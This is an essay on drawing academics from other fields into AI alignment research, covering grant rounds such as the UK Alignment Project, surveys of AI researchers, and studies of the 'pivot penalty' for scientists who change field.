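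OpenAI made the most direct appeal to newcomers. In December 2023, it and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on aligning systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 for a year for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI required no experience of alignment and was "actively looking" for people working on it for the first time. It promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline. Five months after the launch, the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned and the company disbanded the team, so anyone planning a career around its support had reason to be cautious.

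More money has followed. In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. A fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, but its calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and synthetic content as well as AI agents (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Some offers are much smaller. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The credits would help someone who already has a salary try an idea, but would not pay for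 a change of career.

| Round | Sum | Applications | Awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $6.5 million | Almost 300 | 37 | $176,000 |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2023 | $10 million offered | No figure given | No figure given | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | No figure given | 27 | $370,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | No figure given | 11 | Over $450,000 |
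| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | £450,000 |

The definition of safety varied between these rounds, and inflation makes the early sums look smaller than they were. The table still shows that funders now offer much more per project than in 2015. None of these funders has published how many of its grantees had never worked on alignment before.

### The Alignment Project's applicants

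The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads and launched on 30 July 2025, is the largest of these rounds and was the most deliberate attempt to bring in other disciplines. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, hoped it would "attract brilliant minds from other fields", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's research questions covered both alignment and AI control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if it tries to. The institute chose areas because it thought AI safety researchers underrated them.

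UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. The first stage was easy, since applicants only had to describe the problem and the expected results in up to 500 words each, justify the budget in up to 200, and list their five most relevant earlier works. They had six weeks, mostly in August, when many academics are away.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. That is an average of fewer than two per institution, so interest was not confined to a few centres that already specialise in AI safety. But a researcher could write the 1,200-word application in a few days, and a possible grant of up to £1 million is a good reason to do so even without a strong interest in alignment. The number of applications is therefore stronger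 evidence that many academics would consider working on alignment if they were funded than that hundreds were ready to change subject.

Assessors judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and whether the team could deliver. They shortlisted 101, about one in eight. Each shortlisted team then spent a planned four weeks working with a research sponsor from the institute or its network to improve the proposal, its budget and its account of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions, and the sponsors had no vote. Sixty projects won funding, 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications.

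The sponsors may have helped newcomers a great deal. An economist who has never worked on alignment may have a good technique but little idea of which problem it would help with, and a month with a specialist can show her before she commits herself. The team criterion worked against newcomers, because assessors looked for relevant expertise and a track record. How hard this was on outsiders depended on whether the assessors counted, say, a theorem about auctions as relevant to the incentives of AI systems.

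### How much the fund awarded

Official accounts of the £27 million differ. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as money "now available" for alignment research, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* described it as the total fund. But by August the UK AI Security Institute reported that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

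These accounts are consistent if £27 million was the whole fund and the first round used all of it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, which it said would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved in the current round. The government had also promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not take place. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It already runs some, such as a Challenge Fund of up to £200,000 per project, but UK AISI's *Grants* shows that these cover subjects such as cyber-attacks and infrastructure resilience as well as safer AI systems.

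The average award was therefore about

£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000,

or roughly $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. The cash average may be lower. Amazon's cloud-computing business offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch, and it is unclear whether the total includes them. If it does, and the projects used them all, the average was about £367,000 in cash.

The fund began with just over £15 million, enough for only about 33 projects at the average award. New backers added another £12 million, which nearly doubled that number. Funding the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those teams presumably did not merit funding, but METR's experience of having more money than people does not seem to apply to academics who can stay at their own universities. According to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI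 alignment project*, Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. The Alignment Project spent about three times as much in a single round.

It may also have added noticeably to the number of people in the field. If a researcher costs a university £100,000 a year, including overheads, an award of £450,000 would pay for two people for a little over two years, and 60 awards would pay for about 120. In the 2025 count, around 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety. But the real addition is smaller if many of the 120 would have worked on alignment anyway.

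### Who received the money

The 60 projects are in eight countries and cover subjects including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The project by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT comes closest to what Irving called for, which was well-posed problems in each discipline's own language. Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. In this project, they model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study what designers could achieve by choosing what a system remembers and forgets, which is not possible with human employees.

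Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Ganguli on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Standard optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. Silverstein has moved a long way from physics, but Ganguli had already received funding from Open Philanthropy's earlier call.

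Other awards went to people who already worked on AI safety. Bengio's LawZero received an award for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, won funding for five researchers to spend two years studying how models detect that they are being tested. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the project's three leaders already ran groups on AI safety, security or alignment.

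Some cases are harder to classify. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari are also joining the statistician John Duchi to study what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences (Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Van Roy has long studied how machines learn from rewards, so the first project may be close to his earlier work. A publication database might count all three professors as newcomers or none of them, depending on which earlier papers were classified as alignment.

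These projects are not a representative sample, because the institute chose three of them to illustrate the range of its awards and universities announced the others. But the list of awardees is public, so somebody could look up each project leader's earlier papers, count the leaders who had never published on alignment, and check in 2029 who had stayed in the field. Comparing them with the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted teams would be better still, since Swedish researchers who lost a targeted competition moved towards its topic about as fast as the winners did.

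### What academics told Marius Hobbhahn

Grant figures leave out people who never applied. Before he founded Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen and spent several years telling other academics about AI safety. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students. Some were long discussions, and others were short chats beside a poster at events for young machine-learning researchers.

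Most of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to were more open to alignment than he had expected. They asked sensible questions and often wanted to know how they could contribute, but they rarely changed what they worked on, even when they agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could help. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worry about AI and suggested some feasible projects.

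For students, the main obstacle was the risk to their careers. They knew that few academics worked on AI safety and that others often dismissed it as not serious or too abstract. They cared most about how to combine safety research with an academic career. It helped to name respected academics who had done so, such as Bowman and Jacob Steinhardt.

How he presented the problem also mattered. People took him less seriously when he started with human extinction, because they could not see how AI would cause it and suspected him of seeking attention. Technical descriptions worked better, such as saying that nobody can see why a neural network gives a particular answer, or that a system may fail in situations unlike its training. It also helped to suggest projects close to the person's existing work, such as interpretability for people who worked on neural networks and reward design for those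 who trained agents by reward. People tended to ignore blog posts he sent them but took papers seriously, even ones no journal had reviewed.

Many listeners also assumed AI was just a tool that would do what people wanted. They worried more about governments using it for surveillance than about a system pursuing the wrong goal. Others thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical software. Hobbhahn blamed safety researchers for not explaining themselves properly.

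The few professors and postdocs he spoke to were the most dismissive. He suggests this was because their status depends on their current field, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He warns against relying on this pattern, since he spoke to only a handful of professors and some were interested. If the pattern holds more widely, it favours recruiting beginners. But the doctoral students he spoke to had often committed themselves to a subject and could not see how to leave it safely, and the bachelor's and master's students, who were the most receptive, were years away from doing research.

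People were often more eager to describe their existing topic in the language of AI safety than to change it. Hobbhahn finds this understandable for a student weighing risk against reward, and admits he has done it himself. He recommends pointing it out politely.

His evidence is informal, since he kept no systematic record and followed up with few of the people he met, most of whom belonged to one European network. The later conversations went better, but he can't be sure why, because he had also become more senior and more practised by then. He thinks it was partly because AI systems had improved enough for people to imagine the danger. He knows of people who entered the field because of these conversations. One reader, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics, agreed with almost all of his account but found that the best argument depended on the listener's politics. Left-leaning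 academics responded to arguments about bias and unemployment, while conservatives were often quite receptive to warnings about extinction.

Tübingen now has at least three group leaders working on AI safety. The three who won the Alignment Project award joined the ELLIS Institute between October 2023 and October 2025. Much of the city's senior expertise therefore came from hiring people who already did this research, rather than from persuading existing professors to take it up.

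### Surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey suggests that Hobbhahn's experience was fairly typical. AI Impacts, which FLI funded in 2015, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that just over half considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. Researchers with these views have little reason to switch to alignment.

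In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about particular ideas and objections. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek things such as resources and self-preservation. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the field's ideas. This could mean that learning about the ideas makes people more concerned or, just as possibly, that people who are already worried read more about them.

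The lower level of concern in the University College London survey is probably due partly to its wording. A person can accept that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously while thinking extinction very unlikely. People who care about the subject may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

Opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI and contacted them again about five or six months later. About half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023, *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*). This could be as little as reading some papers, so the share who changed subject was probably much smaller. Still, an interview costs little compared with a grant, and it would be a good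 return if even one in 100 led a researcher to change subject.

None of these surveys covered what it would take for a particular researcher to spend the next five years on alignment, which is what a funder would most like to know. Myers and Tham's imaginary grants would be a good way to find out. A survey could vary the grant's size and length, how close the topic was to the professor's own work, and whether the department would count the papers towards promotion.

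### Whether the field is insular

Some critics think academics stay away because alignment researchers have not made room for them. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community with roots in effective altruism that sustains itself through its own web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize contests. On this view, some of the field's recruitment methods also select people who already share its assumptions. Transformer's article on the field's insularity makes a related complaint, that a close-knit group may be too ready to find the dangers it expects.

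Hobbhahn's account supports part of this charge. He had underestimated how much academics already knew about interpretability and robustness, and concluded that safety researchers sometimes reinvented existing work. Employers also rely on personal recommendations, which makes it harder for people without connections to enter the field.

Co-authorship gives a rough measure of the separation between safety and ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap!* analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within one community or the other. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems, because many collaborations would be internal even if people chose co-authors at random. Half would be if the communities were the same size, and 68% would be if one were four times as large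 as the other. Most scientists also prefer to work with people who study the same things. The figure describes ethics researchers as much as safety researchers, so it can't show which side excludes the other.

Defenders of the field can reply that academics isolated it first. While the stigma was strong, alignment researchers could hardly rely on university departments to hire them or conference reviewers to judge their work fairly, so they set up forums and non-profits instead. This explains how the field became insular, but it is a weaker defence now that the main conferences accept more than a thousand safety papers a year.

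The Alignment Project is better evidence of openness. Its seven advisory board members include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the theoretical computer scientist Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neuroscience. Only one member, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, runs an organisation that grew out of the alignment community, although Bengio, who is also on the board, now leads a safety non-profit. However, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and the funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. An academic might worry less about a clique of alignment researchers than about companies helping to choose who studies the risks of their products.

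OpenAI says that its money did not influence the selection. It also says it wants outsiders who disagree with it, because research tied to current methods of building AI may be of little use if those methods do not lead to the most powerful systems. The field would then need work that started from other assumptions. A field of close colleagues is also likely to make the same mistakes. These are reasons to fund people who remain partly outsiders, and an economist who keeps her post and her old collaborators may be more useful in that way than one who joins an alignment organisation.

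### The surge of attention since September 2026

Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, described the reaction. In a Quinnipiac poll from the same month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

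Nobody has yet published data on whether this has led academics to work on alignment. A professor who became interested in September would barely have had time to read the main papers by December, and she would not present her first results at a conference until well into 2027. Grant applications would show interest sooner, but the Alignment Project had no open call that autumn. Fellowship applications may give the first sign, although they were already rising quickly and mostly come from beginners.

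The attention may also reduce the stigma of studying alignment, because a professor no longer has to explain to her department why anyone would study it, and Hobbhahn found people easier to talk to once they could picture the danger. But the September warnings were about extinction, the argument that had put off many of Hobbhahn's listeners, so some academics may now associate alignment more closely with alarm and politics. Academics whom the news persuades will still face the same obstacles as the doctoral students in Tübingen, who often agreed that the problem was serious but still needed to publish papers in their own field.

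## How well researchers do after they change field

Academics who move into alignment help the field only if their work there is good. In other fields, researchers have on average done worse after changing subject. The further a paper is from its author's earlier work, the less likely it is to become influential. But outsiders have also solved problems that specialists could not, and some medical subfields gained important papers when new people came in.

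### The pivot penalty

The largest study of such changes appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They needed a number for how far each paper departed from its author's recent work, and they got it from the journals she cited. They counted the new paper's references to each journal and compared them with the references in her papers from the previous three years:

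pivot size = 1 − Σ *a*(*j*)*b*(*j*) ÷ (√Σ *a*(*j*)² × √Σ *b*(*j*)²)

Here *a* is the number of references to journal *j* in the new paper and *b* is the number in the earlier papers. Pivot size is 0 if she cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if she cites none of them.

Suppose a complexity theorist's recent papers cite one theory journal 8 times and another 6 times. Her first paper on debate cites the first of these journals 3 times and a machine-learning journal 4 times. Only the first journal appears on both lists, so the sum on top is 3 × 8 = 24. The two square roots are 5 and 10, which gives

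1 − 24 ÷ (5 × 10) = 0.52.

Some papers on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. A virologist who had studied a related coronavirus in camels had a pivot size of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. A researcher who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine scored 0.51. Another, who had mostly modelled patterns of urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

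Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than was normal for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. When a scientist publishes in a new broad field (a physicist in biology, for example), her average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and her chance of a high-impact paper falls by about 40%.

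The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it has grown over time. It also appears among inventors in 1.7 million American patents. The penalty is larger when unpublished papers are counted. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were later published in a journal or other formal outlet, but only about two thirds of those with the largest pivots were published within five years. If two thirds of large-pivot preprints are published and 2.2% of those succeed, a large-pivot preprint has about a 1.5% chance of success.

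### Comparing researchers with themselves

People who change field may differ from those who stay; perhaps they were already doing badly and would have written weak papers in their old field too. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person to test this. The table gives their estimates, for papers from 2005 to 2010, of how much the chance of a high-impact paper falls as pivot size goes from 0 to 1.

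| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of high impact |
|---|---|
| All papers | 7.5 percentage points |
| Papers by the same person | 4.1 points |
| Papers by the same person in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Nearly half of the penalty reflects who changes subject, and the rest remains when we compare papers by the same person. The last row compares papers by one author in the same journal, which reach similar readers. Weaker journals and unfamiliar audiences can therefore account for only about a quarter of the fall between a researcher's small pivots and large ones. Much of the remainder probably comes from the work itself, because the researcher knows less about the new subject.

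Even comparing papers by the same researcher can mislead, because she may change subject at a bad moment, for instance when she has run out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for scientists whom an outside event had pushed to change subject. They collected 13,455 retracted papers and found 18,505 researchers who had cited one of them at least twice before its retraction but had not written it. The retractions suddenly made work these researchers had been building on look unreliable. A matched comparison group had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

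This is good evidence that scientists who have to change direction do worse for a while, but weaker evidence of how much worse. Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 implies a penalty of 19 points for a complete change of subject, more than twice the figure for all papers. Forced moves may go worse than chosen ones. But a retraction can also hurt a scientist who keeps working on the same topic, if other people lose interest in the whole topic.

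A smaller test in psychology suggests that this does happen. In 2015 a large project repeated a set of published experiments, and 64 failed to replicate. Among the 843 researchers who had relied on those studies, pivot size rose by only 0.014, but the chance of a high-impact paper fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, gives a drop of more than 100 points per unit of pivot size, which is impossible. The estimate is imprecise, but some of the fall probably had nothing to do with changing subject.

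### What did not remove the penalty

Working with people who know the new subject may not be enough to avoid the penalty. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors write more high-impact papers, but within each kind of team, papers with large pivots still did worse than papers with small ones. The same was true among papers with a grant and among those without. Funded papers mostly stayed close to their authors' earlier work, which fits what Myers found about targeted grants. A substantial penalty remained after controlling for team size, new co-authors, funding, age and earlier success together.

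High-impact papers usually build on conventional combinations of earlier work and add a few unusual ones. Papers with large pivots had many unusual combinations but few conventional ones, which may partly explain the penalty. It did not explain all of it, because the penalty also appeared among papers that were about equally conventional.

Being young did not reduce the penalty much either. One comparison of researchers with themselves found a penalty of 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that, though the differences could be due to chance. A broader comparison found a slightly larger penalty among older scientists.

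Students can face the penalty before they have published anything. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes from another discipline did worse in admissions, although they had hardly any reputation or network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Alignment employers also put great weight on recommendations from people they know, so introductions may be one of the easier ways for the field to help outsiders.

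Admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research, even though they had passed a harder test than other applicants. This weakens the case for recruiting beginners from other subjects, but it is little evidence about students who start out in alignment.

Moving may be easier later in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in roughly their first twelve years and more than average after that. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared researchers with themselves and linked a rise of one standard deviation in specialisation to 25.7% more impact per paper. That gain shrank with experience but never became a loss. These are correlations, and a young scientist may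 switch often because each project failed. Still, they are some evidence that established professors are not always the worst people to move. A professor can also start a second subject while her students continue with the first.

### The rush to study COVID-19

While retractions push scientists out of a subject, COVID-19 pulled them into one. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about the disease, which had been unknown six months earlier. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 such papers from that year. In more than 80% of fields, scientists who wrote about COVID-19 were on average older than colleagues who did not, and their earlier papers had been more influential. They also worked in larger teams than usual, with an average of 1.5 more authors per paper, and with more new co-authors.

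These papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by its journal, using the share of the journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had reached the top 5%. Papers on COVID-19 appeared in higher-scoring journals than other papers with the same pivot size, which is unsurprising during a pandemic. But authors whose earlier work was far from COVID-19 did worse than those whose work was closer to it, and for them this penalty offset most of the topic's advantage.

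However, the penalty was less widespread among COVID-19 papers, appearing in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Part of this difference is noise, because some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers. Specialists may also have had less of a head start because the virus was new to everyone, and journals may have been more willing to publish work by unfamiliar researchers.

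The study's data end in December 2020, so they cannot show how many of these authors stayed. Any who returned to their old subjects in 2021 had put effort into learning a new field but used what they learned only briefly. Recipients of targeted grants also tend to return to their old subjects when the funding ends. This hardly matters for a vaccine, since the work was needed at once. A field that expects to need people for decades would gain much less from a brief influx.

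### After the death of a star

Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A program grouped papers by subject to identify the 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked. The economists compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

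After a death, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield. Everybody else published 8.6% more, and within five years this made up for the loss. Nearly all the growth was in papers that later received many citations:

| Rank of the paper by citations | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| Next 4% | +26% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
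| 50th to 75th percentile | +3% (not significant) |
| 25th to 50th percentile | +1% (not significant) |
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |

The people responsible were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's old rivals. Few were new to research. They worked on the subfield's central topics and brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work became about 14% more common, while papers that did cite it did not increase.

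The stars do not seem to have deliberately kept these people out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and only three had edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to challenge a famous person on her own subject. Fewer people also seem to have entered where the star's surviving collaborators formed a close group, or had influence over grants and journals. If alignment is as close-knit as its critics say, it may be putting off some outsiders who would do well in it.

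The subfields in this study are small, with an average of 76 related papers by the time of the death, so many of the outsiders were probably biologists from a neighbouring topic rather than physicists. On the pivot scale, many of their moves might be closer to the camel virologist's than to the crime modeller's.

### Outsiders in open contests

The website InnoCentive provides evidence about people from more distant fields. Companies used it to publish research problems that their own laboratories had usually failed to solve, and offered prizes averaging about $30,000. Anyone could enter, and the company judged each solution without knowing who had sent it. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied who won.

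The site published 166 problems while its membership grew to about 80,000. Just under 1,000 people sent in solutions, and the companies accepted at least one for 49 of the problems. That 30% success rate is high, given that some companies had already spent several years on their problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed entrants about how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each step further from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Women, whom the two researchers expected to have had less access to the centre of their professions, were also more likely to win.

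The result for distance is based on only 39 winners and was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Entrants also judged their own distance from the problem. The companies may have preferred unusual answers because their own staff had already tried the usual ones. Still, the result is plausible. About two thirds of the entrants surveyed had a doctorate, so most were experts in some field. Nearly three quarters of the winners had based their solution at least partly on an existing one, their own or somebody else's. A chemist who recognises a problem from her own field can sometimes solve in a few weeks what a company's biologists could not solve in years.

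The site's staff also helped each company describe its problem in two or three pages that scientists from many fields could understand. Geoffrey Irving wants alignment problems to be written this way too. Entrants kept their jobs and did not need to learn another whole field. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, about three working weeks.

*Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* points out that distance from a problem improves a solver's chance of winning but can also discourage her from entering. Those who enter anyway may be the ones who have already seen how to solve the problem, which would help explain why they win.

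### Why outsiders can fail on average and still be useful

Among the least cited tenth of papers, large pivots were almost twice as common as small ones. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the top few per cent by citations, and the gap was wider at the very top than lower down. The earlier findings could be reconciled if outsiders had many failures and a few great successes, but the citation data fit only the first half of that explanation.

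The difference comes more from who is in each study. Hill and colleagues included nearly every paper by every established scientist, whether the scientist moved because she had a good idea or because her old grant had ended. InnoCentive's entrants chose one problem out of many, presumably because they thought they could solve it. The outsiders who arrived after a star's death also chose when to enter, and some may have held back an idea for years. A person who moves because she has noticed that her methods fit a particular problem will probably do better than the average mover.

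A company that runs a contest also needs only one good answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the pivot study's figures are treated as rough chances of success, a sponsor needs 9 specialists, at 7.4% each, or 32 outsiders, at 2.2% each, for an even chance of at least one success. If specialists are scarce and outsiders are plentiful, asking 32 outsiders may be easier. A tenth specialist may also add very little if the specialists have all been trying the same approach, because their attempts are then not independent. But 31 of the 32 outsiders will probably have nothing to show for their time. They would each lose a few weeks in a contest, but years if they were professors who had changed field.

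The penalty falls mainly on the papers a researcher writes while she is moving, because pivot size compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work. Once the theorist has written about debate for three years, another paper on debate counts as a small pivot. The study does not show whether she eventually does as well as somebody who was always in the field. The doctoral students who changed discipline did not catch up by graduation. A funder that judges established scientists two years after they move will mostly see their worst work.

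### What citation counts miss

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not what it is worth to anyone else. A mover may accept a lower chance of success because the new problem matters more. If changing field cuts the chance of a high-impact paper by 40%, it still pays, from society's point of view, whenever a success in the new field is worth more than

1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

times as much as one in the old. Many people who worry about advanced AI would say that a success in alignment easily passes that test, but the researcher bears the loss and everybody else gets most of the benefit. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, *Nature* argued in an editorial on the study that science should encourage and reward people who are willing to explore new fields.

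The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, published one review of an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the reviewer praised the study's data and breadth but thought it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as delayed rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned the use of journals in place of fields.

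The published version addresses some of these objections. The penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, whereas it should have shrunk over time if people were just slow to recognise unfamiliar work. They also compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which makes journals' preferences a less likely explanation. The penalty remained when they repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals. The complaint about benefits still stands, because a mover may bring a method that her new colleagues use for decades, or train students who never have to pivot, and neither will show in the citations to her first paper in the new field.

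Journals are an especially poor guide to changes of subject in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Databases often treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a theorist who cites the same conference every year can appear to have changed subject when she has not. Three small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware, were among the ten fields that did not show the usual penalty, though the larger areas of computer science did. The estimates are therefore rougher for people moving into alignment from computer science than for biologists.

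A field as young as alignment may also be easier to join because there is less to learn. The penalty for changing field is less consistent among papers on COVID-19, which gives this some support. But alignment is young mainly in its theory, and testing an idea on a real model requires learning a good deal of machine learning, a large field that is still changing.

Staying in a field can also be risky when the field is changing fast. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine-learning researchers after 2013, when neural networks were displacing older methods. Those who kept to their earlier research directions published more papers, but the papers had less impact, and this disadvantage grew gradually over the decade. The pivot penalty compares moving with staying in a field that mostly keeps its value. A researcher whose methods are becoming obsolete would also lose something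 by staying, so the penalty alone isn't enough to judge whether she would do better to move.

### Whether AI makes it easier to move

AI may now be making old expertise less valuable and new expertise easier to acquire. A complexity theorist can ask a language model to explain a training method, find the relevant papers and write the code for her first experiment. If AI removed the time and expense of learning the subject, it would encourage her to move as much as a grant that paid for the learning. The pivot study's data end before such tools became useful, so the penalty for changing field could be smaller today.

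So far, though, AI seems to have made scientists more productive without making them more adventurous. In January 2026 James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues published a study of 41 million papers. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and advanced faster in their careers. But the tools favoured established areas over new ideas, which may be because AI works best where there is already plenty of data. The scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive. Much of the literature in the sample is also older than today's language models, which can help with far more than analysing data.

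Theoretical computer science, a field alignment researchers would like to recruit from, is changing faster. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it is becoming more common for AI to do almost all the work on papers good enough for the field's major conferences. STOC, one of those conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665.

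The total does not show who wrote the additional papers. They could come from outsiders who can now do theoretical computer science with AI's help, from students, or from established theorists who each submit more. The conference's programme committee seems most worried about shallow work. It says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now limits authors to five submissions each and requires a video in which an author explains the work. If many of the new papers do come from outsiders, AI has made it easier for them to write papers in the field, perhaps without making the field much easier to understand.

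This could help or hurt a researcher who changes field. When papers were hard to write, a good one from an unknown researcher was strong evidence that she understood the subject. Now that they are easier to write, referees may rely more on names they recognise, which they can do at STOC because submissions carry their authors' names. A newcomer would then need a recommendation more than before. Her reputation in her old field may also be losing value, if a paper at a leading theory conference no longer proves as much as it did.

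A proposed change in hiring could help researchers who publish little while they learn a new field. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes an appeal from a group of theory professors, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Under such a rule, a theorist who spent a year learning about alignment and then wrote two good papers would be at little disadvantage against a rival who had written ten, though she would still have to answer questions about a subject she had only just learned.

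## Whether newcomers change their research or only its name

A researcher can avoid the pivot penalty by relabelling her old work instead of changing it. If enough people do this, a funder can spend a lot of money on research that would mostly have happened anyway. The best-known complaint of this kind comes from Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" and came to think that researchers in other fields had taken the word and the money but ignored his idea.

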